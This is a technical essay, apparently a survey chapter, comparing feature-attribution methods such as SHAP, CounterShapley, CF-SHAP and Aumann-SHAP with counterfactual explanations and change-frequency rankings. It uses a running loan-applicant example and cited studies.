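### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers the more general problem of inferring from an attribution how the model behaves near the input, for instance whether slightly less debt would raise the applicant's score. The theorems apply to attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if each feature's score for a sum of two models is the sum of that feature's scores for the two models. SHAP meets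 both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input.

The other condition is that the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks are. Under these conditions, inferring the model's behaviour from its attributions can be no better than random guessing. For any rule that turns the scores into a yes or no, the worst-case chance of correctly answering yes and the worst-case chance of correctly answering no add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

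A result from Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, helps explain why. Suppose a model depends on a single feature $j$ through some function $f$, and the attribution method gives zero to features that the model ignores. Completeness then forces the score of feature $j$ to be

$$\phi_j = f(x_j) - f(x'_j),$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. Only two values of $f$ matter. Suppose an applicant has $5,000 of debt, the baseline is $2,000, and debt gets a score of −8. The model's output might rise steadily as debt falls from $5,000 to $2,000, or it might dip at first and then rise. Repaying $100 would help under one model and hurt under the other, but debt scores −8 under both.

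The theorems don't imply that SHAP misleads on every model. Their practical lesson is to start with a definite question. A user who wants to know whether repaying $500 would help can run the model with $500 less debt. Bilodeau and colleagues find that simple repeated evaluations like this can outperform more complex attribution methods. A counterfactual search works similarly.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by dropping completeness, which they consider too restrictive, while keeping linearity. They build scores for complicated models from scores for very simple ones, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In their two-feature illustration, a feature's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the other feature. The method falls outside the theorems' conditions, but the average doesn't show which combinations of changes would reverse a decision.

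Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction alone did not. By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can isolate tiny regions of the input space, so it can make any predictions on a finite set of other inputs without changing the SHAP values for the original input. SHAP values become informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is limited. Counterfactuals face a similar limit.

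How informative a counterfactual is depends on whether it is the closest input with a different decision. If it is, it is informative even for deep trees, because every closer input must get the original decision. If not, it shows the decision only at that one point. Practical searches don't guarantee the closest input, so their results are of this less informative kind. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

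These results therefore give counterfactuals no general advantage over scores. Knowledge of the model makes either form useful. Suppose our applicant knows that the score is a plain sum and that the application is 20 points short. SHAP values measured against a person with all four better values show how many points each improvement would add, so the applicant can find all three flip sets by addition. If the SHAP values were measured against past applicants instead, the applicant would also need to know how many of those people had each better value to find the flip sets.

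One positive result for scores concerns the whole model rather than a single decision. Practitioners often average the absolute SHAP values over many people and drop features with small averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero throughout the data. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data. They prove that a small average does justify dropping the feature if one first shuffles each column of the data separately.

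*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rank the features differently. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no single attribution method can always point towards helpful changes and also remain stable when the input changes slightly. Their proof also covers counterfactuals. They suggest, among other things, providing several attributions instead of one, which would bring attributions closer to a list of flip sets.

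### What scores add

Attributions cover every feature, including those that helped. The applicant with the better income has 52 points, and the flip sets are {debt} and {history}, neither of which includes income. With past applicants as the baseline, the SHAP values are +9.6 for income, −5.4 for history, −4.0 for debt and −1.5 for savings. These values show that income brought the application so close to approval. Someone who saw only the flip sets might take a lower-paid job without realising how much it would hurt the application.

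Scores also stay short when there are many flip sets. No flip set can contain another, and the largest possible number of such sets for $n$ features is

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}.$$

The maximum number of flip sets is 6 for four features, 924 for twelve and 184,756 for twenty. The maximum for twenty features occurs if, for example, each feature is worth one point and the applicant is ten points short, so that improving any ten features changes the decision. Twenty equal scores and the size of the shortfall explain that decision much better than the full list of flip sets.

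Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer one simple explanation to many, but they argue that simplicity doesn't make up for the missing information and that a system can show the most relevant counterfactuals first. In the Facebook study, they penalized the use of obscure pages in explanations. One user's first explanation then changed from two little-known pages to four popular ones, including Pink Floyd and *American Idol*.

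Sorting shortens the list, but whoever chooses the order also decides what the recipient doesn't see. If a lender showed our applicant only {income, debt}, the applicant wouldn't learn that a better credit history could take the place of lower debt. A chart of decision-level scores wouldn't show this either, but it would at least show that credit history counts as much as debt.

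## Dividing the change in the model's score among the changed features

Ranking changes by their effect on the score is easy in the loan example, because the score is a simple sum and each change adds a fixed number of points regardless of order. Most machine-learning models are not simple sums, and the effect of one change often depends on which other changes came before it. Ranking the changes then requires deciding how to divide their combined effect among them.

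Suppose a second lender has a model of this kind. Its score runs from 0 to 1, the lender approves anyone who reaches 0.50, and one applicant's score responds to income and debt like this:

| Changes | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Better income alone | 0.40 |
| Lower debt alone | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Neither change flips the decision alone, so {income, debt} is a flip set and each feature gets half the credit for the decision. Changing both raises the score by 0.60. Changing only income raises it by 0.20 and changing only debt raises it by 0.10, so the remaining 0.30 appears only when both change.

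### The greedy method and CounterShapley

Meulemeester and colleagues propose two ways to divide the rise in the model's score among the changed features. Both start from a factual $x$ and a counterfactual $c$ that another program has already found. Let $E$ be the set of $K$ features that differ between $x$ and $c$, and let $f(x[S])$ be the score after changing the features in a group $S$ from their values in $x$ to their values in $c$.

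The greedy method tries each of the $K$ changes separately, keeps the one that gives the highest score, and credits it with the gain. It then tries each remaining change on the altered applicant, and carries on until none is left. If $S_{t-1}$ holds the changes from the first $t-1$ steps, step $t$ picks

$$i_t = \arg\max_{i \in E \setminus S_{t-1}} f(x[S_{t-1} \cup \{i\}])$$

and gives that feature the score

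$$f(x[S_{t-1} \cup \{i_t\}]) - f(x[S_{t-1}]).$$

For the second lender's applicant, income comes first because changing it alone raises the score to 0.40, while lowering debt alone raises it only to 0.30. Income is credited with 0.20, the increase from 0.20 to 0.40. Lowering debt then raises the score from 0.40 to 0.80, so debt is credited with 0.40.

CounterShapley applies the Shapley formula to the same changes, so it averages each feature's gain over every possible order:

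$$\varphi_i = \sum_{V \subseteq E \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|V|!\,(K-|V|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[f(x[V \cup \{i\}]) - f(x[V])\bigr].$$

Income adds 0.20 to the score if it is changed first and 0.50 if it is changed second, an average of 0.35. Debt adds 0.10 if changed first and 0.40 if changed second, an average of 0.25. CounterShapley therefore ranks income first, while the greedy method ranks debt first for the same applicant, model and counterfactual.

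The two methods differ only in how they divide the joint gain of 0.30. The greedy method assigns all of it to the later change, while CounterShapley splits it equally. The greedy method starts with the change that has the larger separate gain, so the joint gain goes to the weaker change. With two changes, it therefore ranks the weaker one higher whenever the joint gain is larger than the difference between the separate gains, as it is here (0.30 against 0.10). CounterShapley never does this with two changes, because both get the same share of the joint gain. With three or more changes, the comparison is less simple, since some joint effects may involve one feature and not another.

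The reversal also happens in the paper's opening example, the credit card applicant who needs a higher age and salary. The score rises from 0.2 to 0.95, and the threshold is 0.5. The greedy method changes salary first, which leaves the applicant below the threshold, so salary gets less than 0.3 of the 0.75 increase and age gets more than 0.45. CounterShapley gives salary 53.3% of the increase and age 46.7%.

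A second example in the paper changes four features: sex, state, salary and age. In the greedy chart, sex changes first and brings a modest gain, while salary brings the largest. CounterShapley gives sex 40.6% and salary only 23.2%. Changing the applicant's sex does little alone but makes the other changes much more effective, and salary looks powerful in the greedy chart because it changes after sex and state. An auditor who looked only for the longest bar in that chart could miss how much depends on sex.

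The greedy chart shows a route on which each step raises the score as much as possible. Meulemeester and colleagues suggest it for people who want such a route and advise against it for anyone who wants to estimate each change's effect precisely in a complex model. For $K$ changes, the greedy method needs $1 + K(K+1)/2$ runs of the model, counting the run on the unchanged applicant, while CounterShapley needs $2^K$. Both need four runs for two changes, but ten changes take 56 runs with the greedy method and 1,024 with CounterShapley, and twenty take 211 and more than a million. Most searches are designed to keep the list of changes short, so the extra runs often don't matter. For a model that is a plain sum, the two methods give identical scores.

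### What the scores add up to

Both sets of scores add up to $f(c) - f(x)$, the full change in the model's score from the factual to the counterfactual. In the example this is 0.60, although the applicant needed only 0.30 to reach the threshold. The features therefore also get credit for the 0.30 of overshoot. A counterfactual that stopped at 0.50 might divide its 0.30 among the features in different proportions.

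A change can also be necessary and have a negative CounterShapley value. Suppose two changes, A and B, take an applicant from 0.20 to 0.55. A alone gives 0.45 and B alone gives 0.05, so both are necessary. A adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, which averages to 0.375. B subtracts 0.15 if it comes first and adds 0.10 if it comes second, which averages to −0.025. An applicant who skipped B because of its negative value would reach only 0.45. Meulemeester and colleagues found a case like this in a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on wine ratings. One of the changes in a counterfactual had a negative CounterShapley value, but without it the class did not change. The greedy chart did not show the problem, because the greedy method adds such a change only after the others have made it helpful.

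The paper proposes a third chart, which plots the model's score for every subset of the changes to show which combinations work. It takes no more runs of the model than CounterShapley does. It can also reveal unnecessary changes, such as a change of occupation in one counterfactual for census income data. For a short list of changes, this chart seems the better choice because it keeps all the detail that the single scores average away.

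### Tests on simple models

Meulemeester and colleagues compared CounterShapley with SHAP and LIME on artificial data, using a search program called NICE to find the counterfactuals. They mainly measured how often each method gives a feature a nonzero score. They say the comparisons don't test the quality of the explanations, because nobody agrees on what a correct explanation is.

One test applied the methods to a small decision tree that used three of five features. CounterShapley gave these three features non-zero scores in 44%, 20% and 44% of explanations, while SHAP gave all three non-zero scores in every explanation. Both methods always gave the two unused features a score of zero. LIME gave all five features non-zero scores in every explanation, though its scores for the unused ones were small.

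In another test, a random forest learned from three informative features and three columns of random noise.

| Method | Non-zero scores, informative features | Non-zero scores, noise features |
|---|---|---|
| CounterShapley | 83.8%, 35.5%, 31.3% | 5.0%, 6.9%, 3.2% |
| SHAP | 100% each | 100% each |
| LIME | 100% each | 100% each |

SHAP is not making a mistake by giving the noise columns nonzero scores, even though CounterShapley's result looks clearly better here. A forest that trains on noise picks up some of it, so the noise columns do affect its score a little, and all three methods gave them lower scores than the informative features. CounterShapley's zeros come from the search program, NICE, which tries to change few features. Any feature it leaves unchanged gets zero by definition. The percentages therefore depend more on which features NICE changes than on the formula that divides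 the score among them.

In one test, two classes filled the four quadrants of a square. SHAP and LIME gave the horizontal feature about the same importance everywhere, since both features mattered equally overall. CounterShapley gave it high importance only at points closer to the vertical border between the classes than to the horizontal one. If a search changes just one feature, that feature gets the entire rise in the score, whatever formula is used. The result is still useful to someone who wants to know the smallest change that would move their case into the other class.

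### SHAP with a counterfactual as its baseline

SHAP can use a single input as its baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this version Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* and support it with a uniqueness result. Meulemeester and colleagues write that SHAP cannot score a counterfactual explanation because it compares the factual with the average prediction, but this is true only of SHAP in its usual form.

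If the single input is the counterfactual, SHAP gives exactly the CounterShapley values with the sign reversed. CounterShapley starts at the factual and moves features one by one to their counterfactual values. SHAP starts at the counterfactual and puts the factual values back. Once it has restored the features in a group $S$, the features in $E \setminus S$ still have their counterfactual values, so the formula in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) becomes a Shapley value with

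$$v(S) = f(x[E \setminus S]).$$

Features outside $E$ have the same value in both inputs and never make a difference. Now restore one more feature $i$, and write $V$ for the features that remain changed afterwards, so $V = E \setminus (S \cup \{i\})$. The score moves by

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = f(x[V]) - f(x[V \cup \{i\}]),$$

which is CounterShapley's gain from changing $i$ after $V$, with a minus sign. The weights agree as well. $S$ has $K - |V| - 1$ members, so

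$$|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)! = (K-|V|-1)!\,|V|!.$$

Each group $S$ corresponds to exactly one group $V$, and the two sums therefore match term by term:

$$\phi_i^{\text{SHAP}} = -\varphi_i^{\text{CounterShapley}}.$$

For the second lender's applicant, both methods use the same four inputs but go through them in opposite directions. SHAP starts at 0.80. Restoring the low income first lowers the score by 0.50, to 0.30, and then restoring the high debt lowers it by 0.10, to 0.20. In the other order, restoring the debt lowers the score by 0.40 and restoring the income lowers it by 0.20. Averaging the two orders gives −0.35 for income and −0.25 for debt.

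So the claim that SHAP can't score counterfactuals applies only to its usual baseline. In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) make the more careful claim that a single counterfactual does not rank its features, whereas SHAP scores each one even when the background is a single data point. SHAP gets this extra information by running the model on inputs with only some of the features changed.

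### Many counterfactuals as the baseline

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the SHAP values for a set of baseline inputs are the average of the values for its members taken one at a time, and *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) reaches the same result through regression. Together with the sign reversal, this shows what happens when the baseline is a set of $n$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_n$:

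$$\phi_i = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \varphi_i^{\text{CounterShapley}}(x, c_j),$$

where a counterfactual that leaves feature $i$ alone contributes zero.

The quantity on the left is Counterfactual SHAP (CF-SHAP), which predates CounterShapley. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* to compare a rejected applicant with similar people who succeeded. They argue that someone with a new account and no mortgage learns more from being compared with other customers in that position than with an average that includes many homeowners.

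The first lender's applicant shows how much this matters. The score is a plain sum, so each SHAP value is the feature's points times the share of the baseline group with the better value, with a minus sign. The baseline groups in the table range from the broadest to a single counterfactual.

| Baseline | Income | Credit history | Debt | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All past applicants | −2.4 | −5.4 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
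| All approved past applicants | −6.9 | −7.7 | −6.3 | −2.1 |
| Approved past applicants who differ from this one in only two features | −12.0 | −5.4 | −3.2 | 0 |
| One counterfactual with better income and lower debt | −12.0 | 0 | −8.0 | 0 |

Income rises from third to second to first as the baseline narrows. The better income was held by 20% of all past applicants and 57% of the approved ones. Everyone in the third group had it, because both of the two-change routes to approval include a better income. But savings drops to zero, because this narrow baseline leaves out the longer route, which changes debt, history and savings.

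Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that tabular data rarely contains a neutral reference point. A counterfactual isn't neutral either, but there is at least a reason to choose it, since the applicant wants to know how they differ from someone who got the loan.

SHAP values don't tell a user whether to raise or lower a feature, so CF-SHAP adds a direction to each score. For counterfactuals $x'$ it is

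$$\tau_i = \operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[x'_i] - x_i\bigr),$$

which means "increase" if the counterfactuals have a higher value on average, and "decrease" if they have a lower one. Albini and colleagues illustrate it with two inputs that have nearly the same SHAP values, although one has to lower a feature to change the decision and the other has to raise it. An average can mislead when both directions work. If half of the counterfactuals have a value two units higher and the other half a value one unit lower, the sign says "increase", and the shorter way disappears.

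### Counterfactual-ability

To compare CF-SHAP with other attributions, Albini and colleagues ask how cheaply someone who follows the scores could reverse the decision. They call this *counterfactual-ability*. For an explanation with scores $\phi$ and directions $\tau$, it is

$$CF(x, \phi, \tau) = -\inf \{\, c(x, x') : x' \in A(x, \phi, \tau),\ F(x') \neq F(x) \,\}.$$

$F$ is the decision, $c$ is the effort needed to get from $x$ to $x'$, and $A$ is the set of moves a user might make after reading the explanation. The minus sign gives changes that need less effort a higher value.

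All the users are simulated. Each one changes only the $k$ features that counted most against them, in the directions given, along a straight line until the decision flips. The line runs through percentiles instead of raw values, and the measure of difficulty is the total shift in percentiles, as in Ustun and colleagues' work. In the main test, the user divides their effort among the $k$ features at random, to represent people who find different things hard. In a variant, the effort is proportional to the scores. The researchers acknowledge that real users may behave quite differently.

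The test used three datasets: applications for home equity credit lines (HELOC), loans from Lending Club, and wine quality ratings. Each had its own XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The test covered up to 4,000 rejected cases per dataset, and the counterfactuals for each case were the 100 nearest training examples on the other side of the decision. The result is the percentage of cases in which CF-SHAP gave the easier route minus the percentage in which the other method did. The strongest alternative was SHAP with a baseline drawn from everyone who received the other decision, whether or not they resembled the applicant.

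| Counterfactuals in the baseline | Features the user changes | HELOC | Lending Club | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +7.9 |
| 100 | 3 | +6.3 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| 100 | 5 | +6.4 | +17.1 | +9.7 |
| 1 | 1 | −8.6 | −28.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 3 | −18.1 | −5.0 | +8.2 |
| 1 | 5 | −31.7 | +8.0 | +8.5 |

With 100 counterfactuals, CF-SHAP usually beats the baselines by moderate margins, but it loses on both credit datasets when the user changes only the top feature. This case is important for a ranking because it tests the choice of top feature. The paper's claim that CF-SHAP beats the baselines on all three datasets is therefore too strong.

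A baseline of one counterfactual does much worse on HELOC, and the sign reversal means that its scores are CounterShapley's. This only partly tests CounterShapley as its inventors use it, because the single counterfactual here is the nearest real example, which may differ from the applicant in nearly every feature. A search for few changes would return a much shorter list of changed features. Very large baselines also do badly. On the wine data, with five features to change, using 1,000 neighbours lowers the result to −37.0, presumably because so many neighbours can't all be close.

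The comparison also varies both the scores and the directions users follow. CF-SHAP users follow directions worked out for their own case, while users of the rival methods all follow the same directions, based on how each feature correlates with the outcome in the training data. Some of CF-SHAP's advantage may therefore come from its directions rather than its scores. Using the same kind of directions for every method would isolate the effect of the scores.

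*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) tests more directly whether the match between applicant and baseline matters. The method pairs groups of factuals and counterfactuals so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. It then computes each factual's SHAP values using its partners as the baseline, and keeps only some of the changes, favouring those with large values. Across four datasets, this reached the full effect of the original counterfactuals with 26–45% of their changes. With random pairing, or with the training set as the baseline, the same selection procedure never reached the full effect, and on the German Credit data (1,000 loan applicants) random pairing did not reach 80% of it.

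These results measure the outputs of a group, so they don't guarantee that a given person's decision flips. They suggest that scores with a well-matched baseline are good at picking out which changes to keep. They also suggest that the original counterfactuals contained many unnecessary changes, since an irreducible counterfactual needs all of its changes.

### Applicants who could not exist

All of these methods run the model on mixtures of the factual and the counterfactual. Suppose a counterfactual turns a 20-year-old with one year in their job into a 32-year-old with ten. Both people are ordinary, but CounterShapley also needs the score of a 20-year-old with ten years in the job. The training data probably contains no such person, so the model's score for them is an extrapolation. With only two changed features, that score affects half of the gains that CounterShapley averages.

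Meulemeester and colleagues raise this problem against SHAP, whose mixtures may describe someone as both married and single. CounterShapley uses fewer mixtures, but $K$ changes still produce $2^K - 2$ of them, so for five changes 30 of the 32 inputs are mixtures. The greedy method uses fewer still, but it picks whichever mixture scores highest, so one mixture that the model scores too high can determine the order of all the later steps.

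Albini and colleagues point out that nearest neighbours are plausible because they are real examples. This argument doesn't extend to the mixtures, which take some feature values from the applicant and the rest from the neighbour. A HELOC applicant has 23 features, so if a neighbour differs in all of them, there are more than eight million mixtures. An efficient algorithm for tree models computes exact SHAP values without listing the mixtures, but the values still depend on them.

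Lu and Borgonovo (2025), in *Combining Counterfactuals and Sensitivity Analysis*, divide the change in the prediction into each feature's individual effect and the effects of interactions. They also provide an algorithm that identifies any impossible combinations of old and new feature values the calculation would use. This is an improvement, but if researchers leave those combinations out of the average, the gain from changing a feature is undefined for some orders of change. They then need another rule for dividing the credit.

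### Splitting the joint effect unequally

Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object to a different part of CounterShapley, its equal division of joint effects. They argue that one feature may make a joint effect possible while another only benefits from it. To distinguish these roles, their method divides each feature's change into small steps, such as a fifth of the increase in income, and treats each step as a player in the Shapley calculation. A feature's share of the joint effect is the sum of its steps' shares.

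Let $r(t)$ be the size of the joint effect when each feature $i$ has gone a fraction $t_i$ of the way. As the steps get smaller, feature $i$'s share approaches

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial r}{\partial t_i}(\tau, \dots, \tau)\, d\tau,$$

provided that $r$ is smooth. This follows the straight line on which all features advance together. In the second lender's model the joint effect is 0.30. If it grows as $0.30\, t_{\text{income}}\, t_{\text{debt}}$, each feature gets 0.15, and the totals are CounterShapley's 0.35 and 0.25. Suppose instead that it stays small until the debt is nearly all the way down, and grows as $0.30\, t_{\text{income}}\, t_{\text{debt}}^3$. Then income's share is 0.075 and debt's is 0.225, so the totals become 0.275 and 0.325 and debt ranks first. The four scores in the table at the start of this section are the same in both cases. They leave open which feature ranks higher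 once the values in between count as well.

Belahcen and Mussard call the equal split biased and treat the limit as the correct answer. That seems too strong. The limit is correct for someone who changes all the features in step, but an applicant who pays off their debt this year and gets a raise next year follows a different path.

The paper's experiments suggest that the refinement seldom changes a ranking. On the German Credit data, it ordered the features differently from the equal split in 17 of 138 cases, or 12.3%. In the most dramatic example, from heart disease data, the equal split gives cholesterol a share of +0.0034 in a three-way joint effect, and the refinement gives it −0.0044. The whole joint effect changes the model's score by only 0.0103, though the paper describes the medical consequences of this sign error as severe.

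Yes-or-no features also pose a difficulty because they have no halfway point. For these, the method blends the scores at the two ends. If both features in a pair are yes-or-no, the blended joint effect grows equally with each, so the split is again equal. Yet in the paper's leading example, a loan applicant opens a checking account and clears a poor credit history, and the paper reports unequal shares of 0.1143 and 0.0176. If both features really are yes-or-no, those shares probably come from scoring applicants with fractional feature values, such as a value of about 0.4 for having a checking account.

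Another experiment compares these scores with ranking by the size of each change. Belahcen and Mussard turned an image of a handwritten 1 into a 7 by changing 109 pixels, most important first, and counted how many changes it took for the model to give "7" a probability of at least 0.5. It took 4 with their method, 5 with the equal split, and 14 when pixels were ranked by how much they changed. Using the model's score to rank the pixels mattered much more here than the choice of Shapley rule.

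### Which counterfactual gets the scores

Greedy and CounterShapley scores, like the equal shares for the decision, cover only the features in the chosen counterfactual. When the model is not a plain sum of per-feature terms, a feature that appears in two counterfactuals can get a different score in each, because the other features changed with it differ.

In Belahcen and Mussard's German Credit study, three search programs each found a counterfactual with a score of at least 0.8 for an applicant whose score was 0.144. The checking account contributed most to the change in score in two of the counterfactuals, and a different feature did in the third. For any one counterfactual, the rules for dividing the score agreed on the top contributor, which the paper describes as stable. But for this applicant, the top contributor depended more on the choice of counterfactual than on whether the split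 was equal or unequal.

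## Counting how often each feature changes across many counterfactuals

If the top feature depends on which counterfactual a program happens to find, an obvious remedy is to find many and count. A feature's *change frequency* is the share of the generated counterfactuals that alter it. For counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_n$ of a factual $x$, feature $j$ gets

$$f_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c_{k,j} \neq x_j],$$

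where the bracketed term is 1 if counterfactual $k$ gives the feature a new value and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the change makes no difference, and neither does its effect on the model's score.

The documentation for DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals, gives an example based on census data. A model predicts that a married, self-employed man of 51 with a master's degree earns more than $50,000. DiCE finds ten altered versions of him for whom the model predicts less. Six change his education, four his working hours and three his marital status, and the other features change once or twice each. Education ranks first with a score of 0.6, because it changes in six of the ten versions.

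This method treats a feature as important if flipping the decision often involves changing it. But how often a feature changes also depends on how the program searches, for instance on whether it minimizes the number of features changed or the size of the changes.

### How the generators work

Mothilal and Tan calculated change frequencies with two generators. For one, they ran Wachter and colleagues' search repeatedly from random starting points. Each run looks for one counterfactual independently, so several runs may find the same one.

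The other was DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019). It looks for all $n$ counterfactuals together by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{yloss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2\,\mathrm{diversity}(c_1, \dots, c_n).$$

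The first term penalises counterfactuals that miss the desired output $y$, and the second penalises distance from the factual. The third rewards counterfactuals that differ from one another. It is the determinant of a matrix $K$ that records how similar each pair is. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses a term of this kind with

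$$K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{dist}(c_i, c_j)},$$

apart from a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$, the determinant is $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$. It is zero if they are identical, 0.75 at distance 1, and close to 1 when they are far apart.

Mothilal and Tan scored the features for one case by generating sets of one to eight counterfactuals and averaging each feature's change frequency over the set sizes. They scored the features for a whole dataset by averaging these scores over many cases.

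A small example from the paper shows how these scores differ from attributions. A model gives the positive decision when $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \geq 0.5$, and both features equal 1, so the total is 0.55. Lowering $x_1$ by just over 0.11 flips the decision, and so does lowering $x_2$ by just over 0.5. LIME scores the features 0.34 and 0.07. DiCE's change frequencies are 0.975 and 0.967, because nearly every counterfactual changed both features. A slight change counts as much as a large one, so $x_2$ scores almost as high as $x_1$ despite having less than a quarter of its weight.

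### Comparison with LIME and SHAP

Mothilal and Tan compared the two sets of frequencies with LIME and SHAP on 200 random test cases from each of three datasets. Adult-Income (census records) and LendingClub (loans) have eight features each, and German-Credit has twenty. They averaged every feature's score over the cases for each method, then measured how well the averages correlated.

On LendingClub, all four methods largely agreed because one feature dominates. That feature is the grade the lender gives each loan, based on credit score and other factors. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%.

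On Adult-Income, the agreement weakened as the number of counterfactuals per case grew. LIME ranked weekly working hours only sixth, but Wachter's method changed them almost as often as it changed LIME's top three features. DiCE changed working hours nearly twice as often as it changed sex, which LIME ranked fourth.

The largest differences were on German-Credit. The correlation between DiCE's frequencies and the LIME or SHAP scores stayed below 0.25 for every set size and was sometimes negative. In 98% of cases, DiCE's top two features were the number of credits the applicant already had at the bank and the number of people the applicant had to support. LIME ranked these 13th and 18th. With Wachter's method, the top feature was the credit amount, which LIME ranked 16th.

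The paper suggests that the methods measure different things. Counterfactuals identify features that can change the decision, while LIME and SHAP are closer to measuring which features keep it the same. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't account for the gap between DiCE and Wachter's method, which both use counterfactuals. On German-Credit, Wachter's frequencies correlated better with LIME and SHAP than with DiCE's frequencies. The model, cases and counting rule were the same, so the difference must come from how the two methods generate counterfactuals.

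### Hospital admissions

Mothilal and Tan also studied a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. It uses 222 features: 13 triage measurements of how ill the patient is, 9 demographic details such as race and gender, and 200 yes-or-no features for the patient's complaints.

On average over 200 patients, DiCE's frequencies ranked triage measurements first, LIME ranked complaints first, and SHAP ranked demographic details first. The correlation between LIME and SHAP was almost zero. Someone who saw only LIME's scores might conclude that the model made little use of race or gender, but DiCE and SHAP both suggest that demographic details can matter a good deal.

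Some outside evidence supports the second view. The researchers who first built the admission models also made a smaller one using only the most informative features. They kept 5 of the 9 demographic details and 6 of the 13 triage measurements, but only 8 of the 200 complaints. That was a different model, though, so its features don't show what the neural network relied on.

DiCE's result also has a weakness. The search succeeded 99% of the time when Mothilal and Tan asked for one counterfactual per patient, but when they asked for eight, only 68% of the results were both valid and distinct, and only 53 of the 200 patients got a full set. The problem with SHAP's ranking is that SHAP gave many complaints scores close to zero, and the researchers assigned tied features the worst of the ranks they shared, which pushed the complaints further down.

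### The generator's settings and the loan ranking

The loan example shows how the generator can determine how features rank. Our applicant has three flip sets: {income, debt}, {income, history} and {debt, history, savings}. A generator that minimises the number of changes returns only the first two. Income then scores 1, debt and history score 0.5, and savings scores 0.

With the costs used earlier, three units for a better income and one for every other change, {debt, history, savings} has the lowest total cost. A generator that minimises cost returns only that set, so income, which had ranked first, gets a count of zero.

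The diversity weight can also change the ranking. Suppose DiCE chooses two of the three flip sets, and distance is the number of features that differ. The two short sets are each two changes away from the applicant and differ from each other in two features, so their diversity is 8/9. A short set and the long one are 2.5 changes away on average and differ from each other in three features, so their diversity is 15/16. DiCE picks the second pair only if the diversity weight $\lambda_2$ is more than about ten times the proximity weight $\lambda_1$.

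| What the generator returns | Income | Debt | History | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both two-feature sets | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The cheapest set, when income is costly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {income, debt} and the long set, when diversity has a very high weight | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row. History could also come first in the last row, because {income, history} would work as well as {income, debt}.

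Mothilal and Tan describe their scores as robust to the settings for closeness and diversity. They kept the closeness weight $\lambda_1$ at 0.5, tried diversity weights $\lambda_2$ of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and found correlations above 0.96 between the resulting scores. These weights wouldn't change the ranking in the loan example either, because $\lambda_2$ is never more than twice $\lambda_1$. The test therefore gives little evidence about more extreme weights, and none about different costs or a different generator.

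Other studies find that explanations depend heavily on the choice of generator. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one applicant from the Australian Credit dataset and got widely varying explanations. Brughmans and Melis found high disagreement across more than 192,000 explanations. They warn that someone with several counterfactuals to choose from can include or exclude particular features at will. A lender that wanted to keep race out of a frequency ranking could look for a generator that seldom changes it. The lender may not even need to switch generators, since *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that one method can return several valid explanations for the same case.

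However, *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) found that the average size of each feature's change was very similar to its permutation importance on all the datasets. Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts after a feature's values are shuffled. So counterfactuals can produce a ranking much like that of a standard importance measure, at least when researchers average over a whole dataset. Some of the main differences between the two came from restrictions on which features the generator could change.

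### Random variation, correlated features and sparsity

Change frequencies can also vary between runs with the same settings. DiCE's documentation shows two more such runs for the 51-year-old man, each with ten new counterfactuals. In one run, age ranks first with a score of 0.5 and occupation scores 0.2. In the other, occupation ranks first with 0.5, and the score for working hours falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

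This is about what to expect from ten counterfactuals. If the draws are independent, a frequency near one half has a standard error of about 0.16, so a gap of 0.1 between two features is very weak evidence of a real difference. More draws would reduce this error, but they wouldn't correct a bias in the generator. If the generator never changes income, income will still score zero after a thousand draws.

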